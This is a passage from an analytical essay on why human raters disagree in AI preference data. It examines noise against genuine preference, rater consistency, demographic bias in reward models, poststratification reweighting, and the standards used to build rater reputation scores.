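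Low agreement can reflect differences in preference as well as bad work. By the same arithmetic as in the previous section, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement would arise if raters with identical preferences each made independent mistakes 16% of the time. It would also arise if nobody made mistakes and a 16% minority preferred the other response in each pair. A developer would have reason to look for better raters only in the first case, since the second involves no errors to fix.

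Researchers sometimes treat disagreement as the rater's fault. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* began with six raters and dropped one whose agreement with the other five (0.49) was lower than their agreement with each other (0.56). That rater may have been careless or may have had unusual taste.

### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest disagreements come from factual mistakes. Bai and colleagues describe two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it explains the Electoral College fluently but says that there are 270 electors and that 250 votes win. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270. A rater who picks the fluent answer because they believe the numbers is mistaken, and would probably change their mind on seeing the right ones. But another rater might spot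 the error and still find a flawed explanation more useful than none. Correcting the facts wouldn't settle that rater's disagreement with someone who prefers the first answer, because they differ over how much the error matters.

Vague prompts lead to disagreements in which nobody is wrong. One prompt that Zhang and colleagues examined asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Only the prompt's writer knows which they wanted, and raters are usually judging responses to someone else's prompt. The rating task can be vague too. In *Athena* (2024), agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.76 for safety but only 0.44 for helpfulness, which the paper attributes to the lack of a shared definition of "helpful".

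Raters have almost nothing to judge in a reply to a greeting. If a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot replies "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a rater who has to score the reply out of 100 will enter some number, but it is hard to say what preference that score would reflect.

People's preferences often conflict on political questions. Suppose a user says that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the chatbot agrees. One rater may think that a chatbot should stay out of politics, while another may think that it should say plainly what is right. Collecting more ratings would show more precisely how raters are divided, but it wouldn't reduce their disagreement.

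| Cause | What would settle it | If the same rater judges again |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Checking the facts, or more care | Changes after a slip, but not if the rater lacks the knowledge |
| Underspecified task | A clearer prompt or clearer criteria | Usually the same, if they read it the same way |
| No settled preference | Nothing, as there is no view to find | Often changes |
| Different values | Nothing, short of changing someone's mind | Usually the same |

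*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that most of their initial disagreements came from oversights or different readings, although colleagues may also have persuaded each other.

### Causes in two preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of human ratings. For each of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs of responses, four raters say which response they prefer and how strongly. For HelpSteer2's 12,000 pairs, three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in score. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed on which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of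 MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who clearly preferred it.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
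| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Claimed inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For instance, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Individuals evidently differ a good deal in how much they want to read, although the previous section treated a preference for long answers as a possible shared error.

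Zhang and colleagues show that most disputed pairs differ in ways reasonable people could disagree about. Their evidence doesn't quite support their stronger conclusion, that more than 75% of the disagreements reflect individual preferences or vague prompts rather than rater error. They classified the responses, not the raters' reasons, so they couldn't identify misclicks. If a rater clicks the wrong button on a pair that differs in length, the disagreement looks like one about length. The classifiers also agreed only moderately with each other, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

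Several standard reward models trained on these datasets favored one response about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every individual rating instead of the majority's choice. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

### Disagreement as noise or signal

Researchers long treated disagreement as noise and removed it by taking a majority vote or discarding disputed items. Xu and colleagues want to limit the word "error" to labels given for invalid reasons, such as a misread instruction. They call the remaining differences human label variation and argue that datasets should preserve it because it reflects the plurality of human values, whether or not it improves a model's performance. They compare this to a court that issues a binding majority ruling but also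 publishes the dissents.

Kraus and Kroll reject keeping every label, because even subjective tasks attract careless answers. In their view, how much disagreement to accept depends on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer. Deciding what an unclear image shows allows for some reasonable disagreement, and identifying sexist language depends on the rater's own experience and beliefs. Preference comparisons can fall anywhere on this scale, depending on the prompt. The causes of disagreement also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the subject, notes that ambiguous wording can lead different groups of people to read the same text in systematically different ways.

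Nearly everyone in this debate thinks that some disagreement is error and some is not. They differ mainly over what to assume when they can't tell which it is, and Xu and colleagues concede that telling the two apart remains a practical problem. Having more raters per item helps only partly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 500 response pairs, which shows how opinions vary on each pair but not whether any rater would make the same choice again.

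Indirect evidence suggests that raters' differences are somewhat stable. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 Americans rate the same 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline, for how harmful a helpful answer would be on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 then saw a rater's scores on 100 prompts and predicted that person's scores on the other 50. It was off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it had seen only the group's average scores. If raters had differed purely by chance, their own past scores would have been no better a guide than the average. Some of the improvement may come from people who give high or low scores to everything, though. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% with combinations of traits included.

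### Asking the same rater twice

Asking raters the same question twice is a more direct way to test whether they disagree because of taste or random mistakes. If InstructGPT's raters had differed only in taste, each would have made the same choices the second time, whereas if random mistakes were the only cause, they would have contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted each other.

Few preference datasets test whether raters repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better", although the sample is too small to be sure that this difference is real. When they didn't repeat a choice,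 they may sometimes have chosen a tie rather than the other response.

That is a low figure for people judging answers to their own questions, but it doesn't mean they were guessing. A rater who prefers one response and picks it 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 68% of cases, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Judgments might also drift with a rater's mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress and working conditions change what raters reward. If a whole workforce were under the same strain, its raters would share the same error. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no data yet.

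### Ratings without a preference behind them

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. It starts from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse. On several political issues, people who were asked the same survey question months apart changed their answers almost at random, as if they had no opinion and were answering to be polite.

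The researchers looked for the same behavior in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies in their own conversations. PRISM yielded 44 cases in which one person had given the same reply from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these by hand into four categories:

| Category | Example, with one rater's scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
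|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
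| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Agreement that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The rater who gave the polite greeting 10, 50 and 100 used most of the scale for a reply that hardly anyone could object to. The other classifications are less certain. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference that would explain it, so greetings and similar pleasantries were likely to end up in that category, and all 18 did. They acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently. PRISM's scores also come from whole conversations, so the same reply may have followed different exchanges. The 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers examined only ratings that were already inconsistent.

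To estimate how often raters are inconsistent, Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. Inconsistency was common across raters, with the median rater inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

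Both totals depend on what counts as similar. When the same cutoffs are applied to a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs in an appendix, 55% are inconsistent, nearly three times the share in the main text. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. In four of these pairs, the two prompts differ in meaning. For example, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asks the same about teenagers, and a rater could reasonably score these 15 points apart.

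The researchers also made a stricter count, which included only gaps of more than 30 points between prompts with the same meaning and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between prompts with different meanings. By this standard, 78 of the 673 observations (12%) were inconsistent. The most extreme rater scored one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

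For two of the three pairs with the same meaning, the inconsistencies canceled out across raters, and the average scores for the two wordings were within about a point of each other. For the reactor pair, the second wording scored 15 points lower on average. A single researcher had judged the two requests equivalent. Either they were not quite equivalent, or the wording swayed many raters in the same direction, which would make it a shared error.

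### Consistent raters and stricter ratings

PluriHarms reports that inconsistent raters are also more lenient. The more consistent half of its raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average. It also reports that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, a developer could make a model stricter just by removing unreliable raters.

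But this part of the analysis doesn't compare repeated ratings. PluriHarms has no repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by type of harm and measured how much each person's scores varied within a group:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within one type of harm / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

Two raters might score the same five prompts about self-harm, which range from a question about prevention to a request for methods. One scores all five at 90, for an average of 90 and a ratio of zero, and looks perfectly consistent. The other scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for an average of 50, and looks inconsistent, although they may have read more carefully and might give exactly the same scores next week. A rater could also score all five low, but few people would give the worst prompts a low score. So the measure itself probably produces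 some of the 13-point difference, and it may penalize people for making distinctions.

Another problem with the 18.6% figure is that it seems to add the results of two experiments. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when the panels included only consistent raters and for 11 when they included only inconsistent ones, which adds up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If that is where the figure comes from, filtering out inconsistent raters changes only about 11% of verdicts. Even that is probably higher than in ordinary data, because verdicts change most easily on borderline prompts, and PluriHarms consists mostly of those.

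The researchers also tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from raters' age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological traits. None had a clear effect, so developers couldn't use these to screen out inconsistent raters. The type of harm accounted for more than four times as much of the variation as the individual rater did, which is a problem for reputation systems that give each rater a single score across topics.

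Nobody has yet trained a model on the filtered ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

### Objections: better noise models and inattention

One objection is that existing statistical models can already account for inconsistency, by extending the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate error rate for each rater or a separate difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these extensions exist, and grant that if a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. But they argue that the four categories call for different treatment, and that a single noise model would lump them together. This is their best reply, because a developer who learns that a rating is only 60% reliable still doesn't know whether to discard it, rewrite the question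 or keep it as someone's tentative opinion. They also say that ordinary noise models assume errors go both ways, whereas inconsistent raters lean toward leniency, but this argument is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

Inattention is a simpler explanation, and for now it could explain a good part of the results. PluriHarms raters scored 150 prompts and answered 60 survey questions in a median time of about 65 minutes, so some were surely tired by the end. The researchers say that the rater who gave a chatbot 47 points for repeating a message probably hadn't read it. But they argue that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that inconsistency varies with the wording and the kind of content. However, the paper shows no analysis of raters who passed attention checks, and tired people may well be more easily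 swayed by wording.

Developers could measure each rater's consistency at modest cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items after they first appear and preferably in another session. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank ordinary raters precisely. A rater who makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeats is 70% consistent, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

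Even a perfect consistency score would not show that a rater is right. The nine raters who never clicked on links would choose the dead links again every time. Two raters can also be perfectly consistent and still disagree with each other on half the items, if one takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" and the other takes it to mean "informative".

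## Whose preferences the data record

Differences in how raters understand "helpful" matter more when they are linked to demographic group. If older raters mostly want comfort and younger ones mostly want information, the mix of ages among the raters determines which kind of response the reward model favors. Researchers call this demographic bias, a term they use for three different problems.

The pool of raters may not resemble the model's users, as when most raters are American and most users are not. A few people may supply most of the ratings, as about 20 workers did in Anthropic's early data. Groups may also interpret the same instruction differently, so that men and women who have studied the same definition of "toxic" still disagree about what meets it.

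A developer can correct an unrepresentative pool by recruiting or reweighting, and can cap how many ratings each person gives. Neither step changes how different groups interpret an instruction. Clearer wording helps if some raters misunderstood the instruction, but if they understood it and still disagree, someone has to decide whose interpretation the model should follow.

### How the mix of raters picks the winner

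Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response hopes that the user's faith will bring strength, and another says that healing takes time. Suppose that 80% of nonreligious people and 35% of religious people prefer the secular response. If w is the nonreligious share of the ratings, then:

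share for the secular response = w × 80% + (1 − w) × 35%

| | Nonreligious | Religious | Prefer the secular response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 60% | 40% | 62% |
| Users | 30% | 70% | 48.5% |

Raters choose the secular response more often than the religious one, while users would choose it slightly less often, although nobody has made a mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the secular response 0.49 higher than the religious one, whereas the users' own choices would put it 0.06 lower. The secular response becomes the preferred one when more than a third of the people choosing are nonreligious.

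A reversal like this can happen only if the majorities of the two groups prefer different responses. If 55% of religious people also preferred the secular response, it would win with any mix of raters, and an unrepresentative pool would distort only the margin.

### Different samples, different favorites

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much the choice of raters matters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. The British and American participants roughly matched their countries'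 populations in age, gender and ethnicity.

The researchers then ranked the models by how often each one beat the others, first across all participants and then by region. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only US participants were counted. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa.

Some of this movement is probably chance, since even random samples of 100 participants gave such noisy results that they barely separated the top ten models. The topic of conversation also changed the rankings. The model Zephyr did well on controversial subjects and poorly in open-ended chat, while Claude 2 did the reverse, so a region's ranking partly reflects what its people asked about. But topic can't explain all of the movement, because the researchers found that preferences differed even when people asked the same question.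 In one cluster of conversations, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants had all asked whether God exists.

In a second analysis, Kirk and colleagues tested more directly how an unrepresentative pool affects other people. They drew a group of participants at random, chose one model using the group's average ratings, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 tended to pick worse models for the population than groups of 100 did. In the US sample, so did groups of 100 men compared with 100 representative people. Models picked by 100 white Americans scored worse with nonwhite people than the representative group's picks but better with the population on average, so a developer who tracked only average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white pool.

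No choice of raters would have produced a model that suited everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. The models are now obsolete, and the participants were all English speakers on a crowd-work platform, so the rankings matter less than how much they depended on the sample.

### Preferences that the options hide

Even a perfectly representative pool can choose only among the responses it sees. To find out what those responses leave out, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four responses to each. Three came from a set written to vary in values, two leaning in opposite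 directions and one in between. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

The researchers focused on two scales that political scientists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In every country, participants' choices varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the scales. Nearly all the models' English answers were secular and favored self-expression, and these answers covered the positions of only 41% of participants. That figure may be somewhat low, because the main analysis excludes every choice where a participant preferred Llama's ordinary answer.

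Developers usually collect preferences by having a model write several responses to the same prompt. In this study, only 15% of sets of four responses included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one that emphasized security. Religious raters in the earlier example would seldom have had a religious response to choose. Their ratings would have looked much like everyone else's, and a developer might have concluded that religion makes no difference.

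A model can't learn a preference from feedback if nobody had the chance to express it. Zhang and colleagues tried four standard methods on PRISM's conversations, and none taught a model the missing values, even though PRISM's responses came from 21 different models. Asking one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" worked much better, raising the shares from 15% to 60% and from 30% to 53%.

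They used this method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of about 2,580 sets of responses, so researchers can compare groups on the same items. Ten is still a small number, since a group that makes up a fifth of the raters would contribute about two ratings to such a set.

### Group opinions in reward models

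*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined whose opinions seven openly available reward models favor. The main test compared the models with 60 demographic groups on 493 questions from American opinion polls. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the poll. A similarity score from 0 to 1 measured how closely these percentages matched each group's real answers.

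For each reward model, Elle ranked the groups from most to least similar to the model. If the models shared no tendency, every group's average rank would be near the middle. A Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance, gave a statistic of 295.7 (p < 0.001). The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical order. The rankings were very similar for income groups (0.91) but almost unrelated for citizens and noncitizens (0.05). On the whole, the models were most similar to Southerners with less formal education.

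That is a surprising group for reward models to represent, and the method may partly explain it. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* that on a similar score, a model that spreads its predictions evenly tends to match groups whose answers are also spread out, whatever their opinions. This could explain why groups with more extreme political views ranked low in Elle's results, if their members answer alike and the reward models spread their predictions evenly.

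The test also shows only that the order of the groups isn't random; the gaps between them could still be small. The choice of reward model mattered more than the group, with similarity to PRISM's participants as a whole ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 across the seven models. Three of the seven came from one project, OpenAssistant, so they may well share training data. All seven are several generations old. Answers to American poll questions are also a limited guide to how a reward model scores chatbot responses.

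### Training on one group's ratings

None of these studies shows whether the raters' identity changes the finished model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* by training models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses from a common set of 1,761. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. Raters scored each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, after reading a definition of each.

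Despite the shared definitions, men rated toxicity 18% lower than women did, and Black raters rated emotional awareness 44% higher than White raters did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they most likely describe odds rather than points on the scale. An 18% drop in odds turns a 50% chance of a high rating into a 45% chance.

Raters can read the same definition differently without misunderstanding it. In one example, a user asks angrily about a man who killed a girl, and the model answers with a list of tortures he deserves. One rater might call the answer toxic because it threatens violence, while another might call it emotionally aware because it matches the user's anger. Raters also gave a toxic label to 21% of the responses they labeled emotionally aware.

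Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO, using the same number of ratings from each of two contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

| Ratings used in training | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

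These are differences of 3 to 5 percentage points. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that quality by only 0.083, so there the choice of group mattered more than half as much as the training itself. Only 138 participants were Black, a small sample for a claim about Black raters in general.

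Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining ratings when raters disagreed. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while taking the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158. They conclude that majority votes discard useful minority judgments. Part of the gain may come from having more training examples, since keeping every rating gives about three times as many. But averaging the ratings for each response, which takes minority ratings into account and yields no more examples than a majority vote, reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all.

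### Small differences between people

Other evidence suggests that demographic groups differ less than these studies imply. In PluriHarms, raters' traits explained 2% of the variation. Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), cited by Occhipinti and colleagues, found that demographic labels predict a person's judgments less well than that person's own past ratings do. Members of the same group also disagree a great deal. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement on toxicity within each group (alpha) was only 0.33 to 0.44.

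Some studies find almost no difference between groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports about 23,000 judgments from 550 people on what someone facing a dilemma should do, such as whether to confront a colleague who spreads lies. Men and women each chose the more assertive action 49% of the time. Americans and English people each chose the more empathetic one 42% of the time. The largest gap in empathetic choices was between the youngest raters, at 47%, and those aged 45 to 54, at 41%.

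These are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so differences in opposite directions would cancel out. If men were more assertive about work and women about family, their averages could still be equal. Most of the raters also came from the United States and the United Kingdom, so a gap between, say, Indian and American views wouldn't show up.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared the labels of three language models with those of human raters in four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The estimated chance that a model agreed with a rater stayed between 46% and 55% whatever the rater's gender, race or education. The models agreed somewhat more with white raters in two datasets and with nonwhite raters in another. Disagreement among the raters predicted whether a model would agree with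 any one of them far better than their demographics did.

Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresentation of particular groups isn't a substantial concern when language models label data. This is reassuring about the models, but it is weak evidence that the groups of raters agree, because a model can agree equally often with two groups that disagree with each other. The study also put all nonwhite raters into one category. In the data that Occhipinti and colleagues analyzed, Black raters found social media posts more intimate than the average rater did, and Asian raters found them less intimate. A combined category would partly hide that difference.

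In Occhipinti and colleagues' figures, Black raters' offensiveness scores for comments were 0.052 above average on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a step on the study's five-point scale. Men's and women's scores differed by only 0.003.

A small difference between groups can decide which response a pool of ratings favors, even if it barely helps predict a single rating. Suppose that two groups are equally large, and that 57% of one and 43% of the other prefer response A. Group membership then explains only 2% of the variation in choices, the same share as in PluriHarms. Knowing a rater's group would raise the chance of guessing their choice correctly from 50% to 57%. But a thousand ratings from the first group would almost certainly put A ahead, and a thousand from the second would almost certainly put B ahead. More ratings from the same group would only make the result look more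 certain, as happens when raters share an error.

Demographic traits are therefore a poor basis for judging individual raters, but the mix of groups can still matter when a comparison is close. Averages like those of Taubenfeld and colleagues can't show how often it does. Measuring that would take many ratings from each group on the same pairs of responses, and the two responses in each pair would have to differ enough for the groups to disagree about them.

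### Bias that predates the ratings

A finished model may also favor some groups for reasons unrelated to its raters. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 open models with 971 human raters on intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. For 11 of the models, they had both the base version, which has only learned to predict text, and the final version, which is trained to follow instructions. The base versions already matched White raters more closely than Black raters, by an average of 0.089 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. In the final versions, the gap was 0.047.

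The gap existed before anyone collected preference data, so those data can't have caused it, and the later training seems to have narrowed it. Its size is uncertain because it shrinks when the researchers match the number of Black and White raters per text.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about content moderation in *The Ghost Annotator*. They took cases in which a model gave a comment a label that none of the comment's human raters had chosen, built a profile from the model's uncertainty in those cases, and compared it with the profiles of individual raters. A quarter of all raters counted as close to the model. The share was about 29% among women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and about 22% among men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa.

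The four models tested, from Meta and Alibaba, gave nearly identical results. Lai and colleagues therefore suspect a common cause in the pretraining text, which may contain few African views on what is offensive, but they didn't test this. The pattern held when the model's profile came from three other datasets, but when it came from the same dataset as the raters, young African men were the least similar group for only two of the four models.

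Lai and colleagues compared models with their raters but didn't train the models on the ratings, so the study can't show whether recruiting more raters from a group would bring a model closer to that group. They argue that it wouldn't, because young African men were already the largest group in the dataset, with 169 people. Ali and colleagues did train models on particular groups' ratings, and the models changed. If the bias does begin in pretraining, though, a balanced pool of raters has to correct it, and may see few responses that depart from it.

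### Reweighting the pool

Pollsters have long dealt with samples that don't match the population. One standard correction is poststratification, which gives each group a weight so that its share of the result equals its share of the population:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

In the example about grief, nonreligious people were 60% of the raters but 30% of the users, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Religious people were 40% of the raters and 70% of the users, so each gets 1.75. With 1,000 raters, the calculation is:

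| | Raters | Votes for the secular response | Weight | Weighted raters | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonreligious | 600 | 480 | 0.5 | 300 | 240 |
| Religious | 400 | 140 | 1.75 | 700 | 245 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | | 1,000 | 485 |

The secular response falls from 62% to 48.5%, its true share among users. A developer could apply the same weights in training by multiplying each comparison's effect on the model by its rater's weight. Reputation weighting would work the same way, except that its weights would depend on the rater's record rather than the size of the rater's group. Using both could be self-defeating if reputation scores reduced the weight of the groups that poststratification was meant to strengthen. A later section examines this risk.

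The correction requires knowing which group each rater belongs to and how large each group is among the people the model serves. Developers may not have this information. Someone also has to choose that population, and the weights would differ for a chatbot's current users, the citizens of one country and the people of the world.

Reweighting also reduces precision. The 1,000 weighted ratings above are only as informative as about 727 unweighted ones, because some people count for much more than others. The loss is severe when a group has few raters. If only 10 of the 1,000 were religious, each would need a weight of 70, and one person's change of mind would move the overall result by 7 percentage points. The 1,000 ratings would then be only as informative as about 20 unweighted ones.

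Groups quickly become small when a developer weights by several traits at once. Occhipinti and colleagues' data distinguish two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education, which makes 144 combinations. With 971 raters, that is an average of fewer than seven people per combination, so the researchers used at most two traits at a time. Pollsters often handle small groups with a statistical model that estimates each group's views partly from those of similar groups, but this works only to the extent that similar groups think alike.

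Poststratification also assumes that the members of a group who became raters resemble those who didn't. Everyone in PRISM spoke English and had signed up for online work. Giving more weight to its participants in Asia would amplify the views of English-speaking crowd workers there, who may have more in common with crowd workers elsewhere than with other people in their own countries.

Reweighting also cannot represent a group whose members disagree with each other. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a comment attacking laws that restrict what women may do with their bodies, which four men and four women rated for offensiveness. Each man chose either the middle of the scale or the point just below it. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. Both groups have the same average, so changing the weights of men and women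 would not change the overall average, which describes none of the women well.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tries to get around this by having a language model simulate several points of view within each group, then combining them according to population statistics. Such methods depend on how well a model can imitate people it has little data on. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to judge offensiveness as a Black rater would, the models raised their ratings by 0.080 on average, although real Black raters' ratings were only 0.052 above the mean. The models' answers also matched Black raters' answers less well than when the prompt didn't mention race.

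## What a reputation score measures and how it is calculated

To calculate a reputation score, a developer has to choose a standard for judging a rater's past work, whereas they can look up a group's share of the population. A rater who does well by one standard can do badly by another.

### Reputation, reliability and expertise

Reputation is a score attached to a contributor's identity, based on past work and used to decide access, pay or weight in later work. Reliability, a narrower measure, is the estimated probability that a rater's judgment matches a chosen standard of correctness. A developer can estimate reliability for one batch of ratings and then discard the estimate. The estimate becomes a reputation when it is kept and used to decide the rater's access, pay or weight in the next job.

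Expertise is knowledge of a subject. A cardiologist who has just signed up has expertise but no reputation, and one who clicks through 200 comparisons in ten minutes is probably unreliable despite that expertise. Popularity is other people's approval, such as upvotes, which a contributor can earn by being funny. Identity only lets a platform link ratings from the same person. An account number is enough for that, but a bad score has little effect if the contributor can open a new account.

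Calculating a rater's reputation requires knowing which ratings that person gave. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) note in *Crowd-PrefRL* that public preference datasets, including Anthropic's from 2022, typically don't include both rater identifiers and several people's ratings of the same item. Some newer datasets, such as PRISM, do include rater identifiers.

### Five standards for a good record

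| Standard | What raises the score | What it can't assess |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | Matching answers known in advance | Comparisons with no known answer |
| Expert review | Judging as the reviewer would | Taste, and subjects the reviewer doesn't know |
| Agreement with peers | Judging as most raters do | Errors that most raters share |
| Consistency with oneself | Repeating earlier choices | Whether those choices were right |
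| Approval by the buyer | Delivering work the buyer accepts | Faults the buyer doesn't look for |

Gold questions and expert review work well when raters count objects in a photograph. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that these methods work less well for preferences, because careful raters can legitimately differ from the expert. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A, and the expert and the rater both report their preferences honestly. They will match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A rater who flips a coin will match the expert 50% of the time, so the developer would need about 240 such checks to tell the two raters apart with ordinary statistical confidence. If 90% of people prefer A, the careful rater matches the expert 82% of the time, and about 13 checks are enough.

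Gold questions for preference data should therefore have answers that nearly everyone accepts. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive this requirement mathematically and add that the questions should look like ordinary ones. They used a reward model to help select the comparisons. In experiments on Prolific, these gold questions revealed raters' behavior better than the usual attention checks.

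But comparisons that nearly everyone agrees on are mostly easy. A rater who gets them right has shown attention and basic competence. The developer then uses the resulting score to weight that rater's votes on hard comparisons, where attention and basic competence may not be enough.

Expert reviewers also make mistakes, which compress the scores of the people they review. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) gives the formula for a reviewer and a rater who err independently:

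rate of agreement = (reviewer's accuracy × rater's accuracy) + (reviewer's error rate × rater's error rate)

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will agree with a rater who is right 90% of the time on 74% of items, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 56%. A 30-point difference in accuracy becomes an 18-point difference in agreement. The same formula applies when the reviewer is another rater. A developer who knows the reviewer's accuracy can correct for this, but not if a confident tone misleads both the reviewer and the rater, because the rater then gets credit for a mistake.

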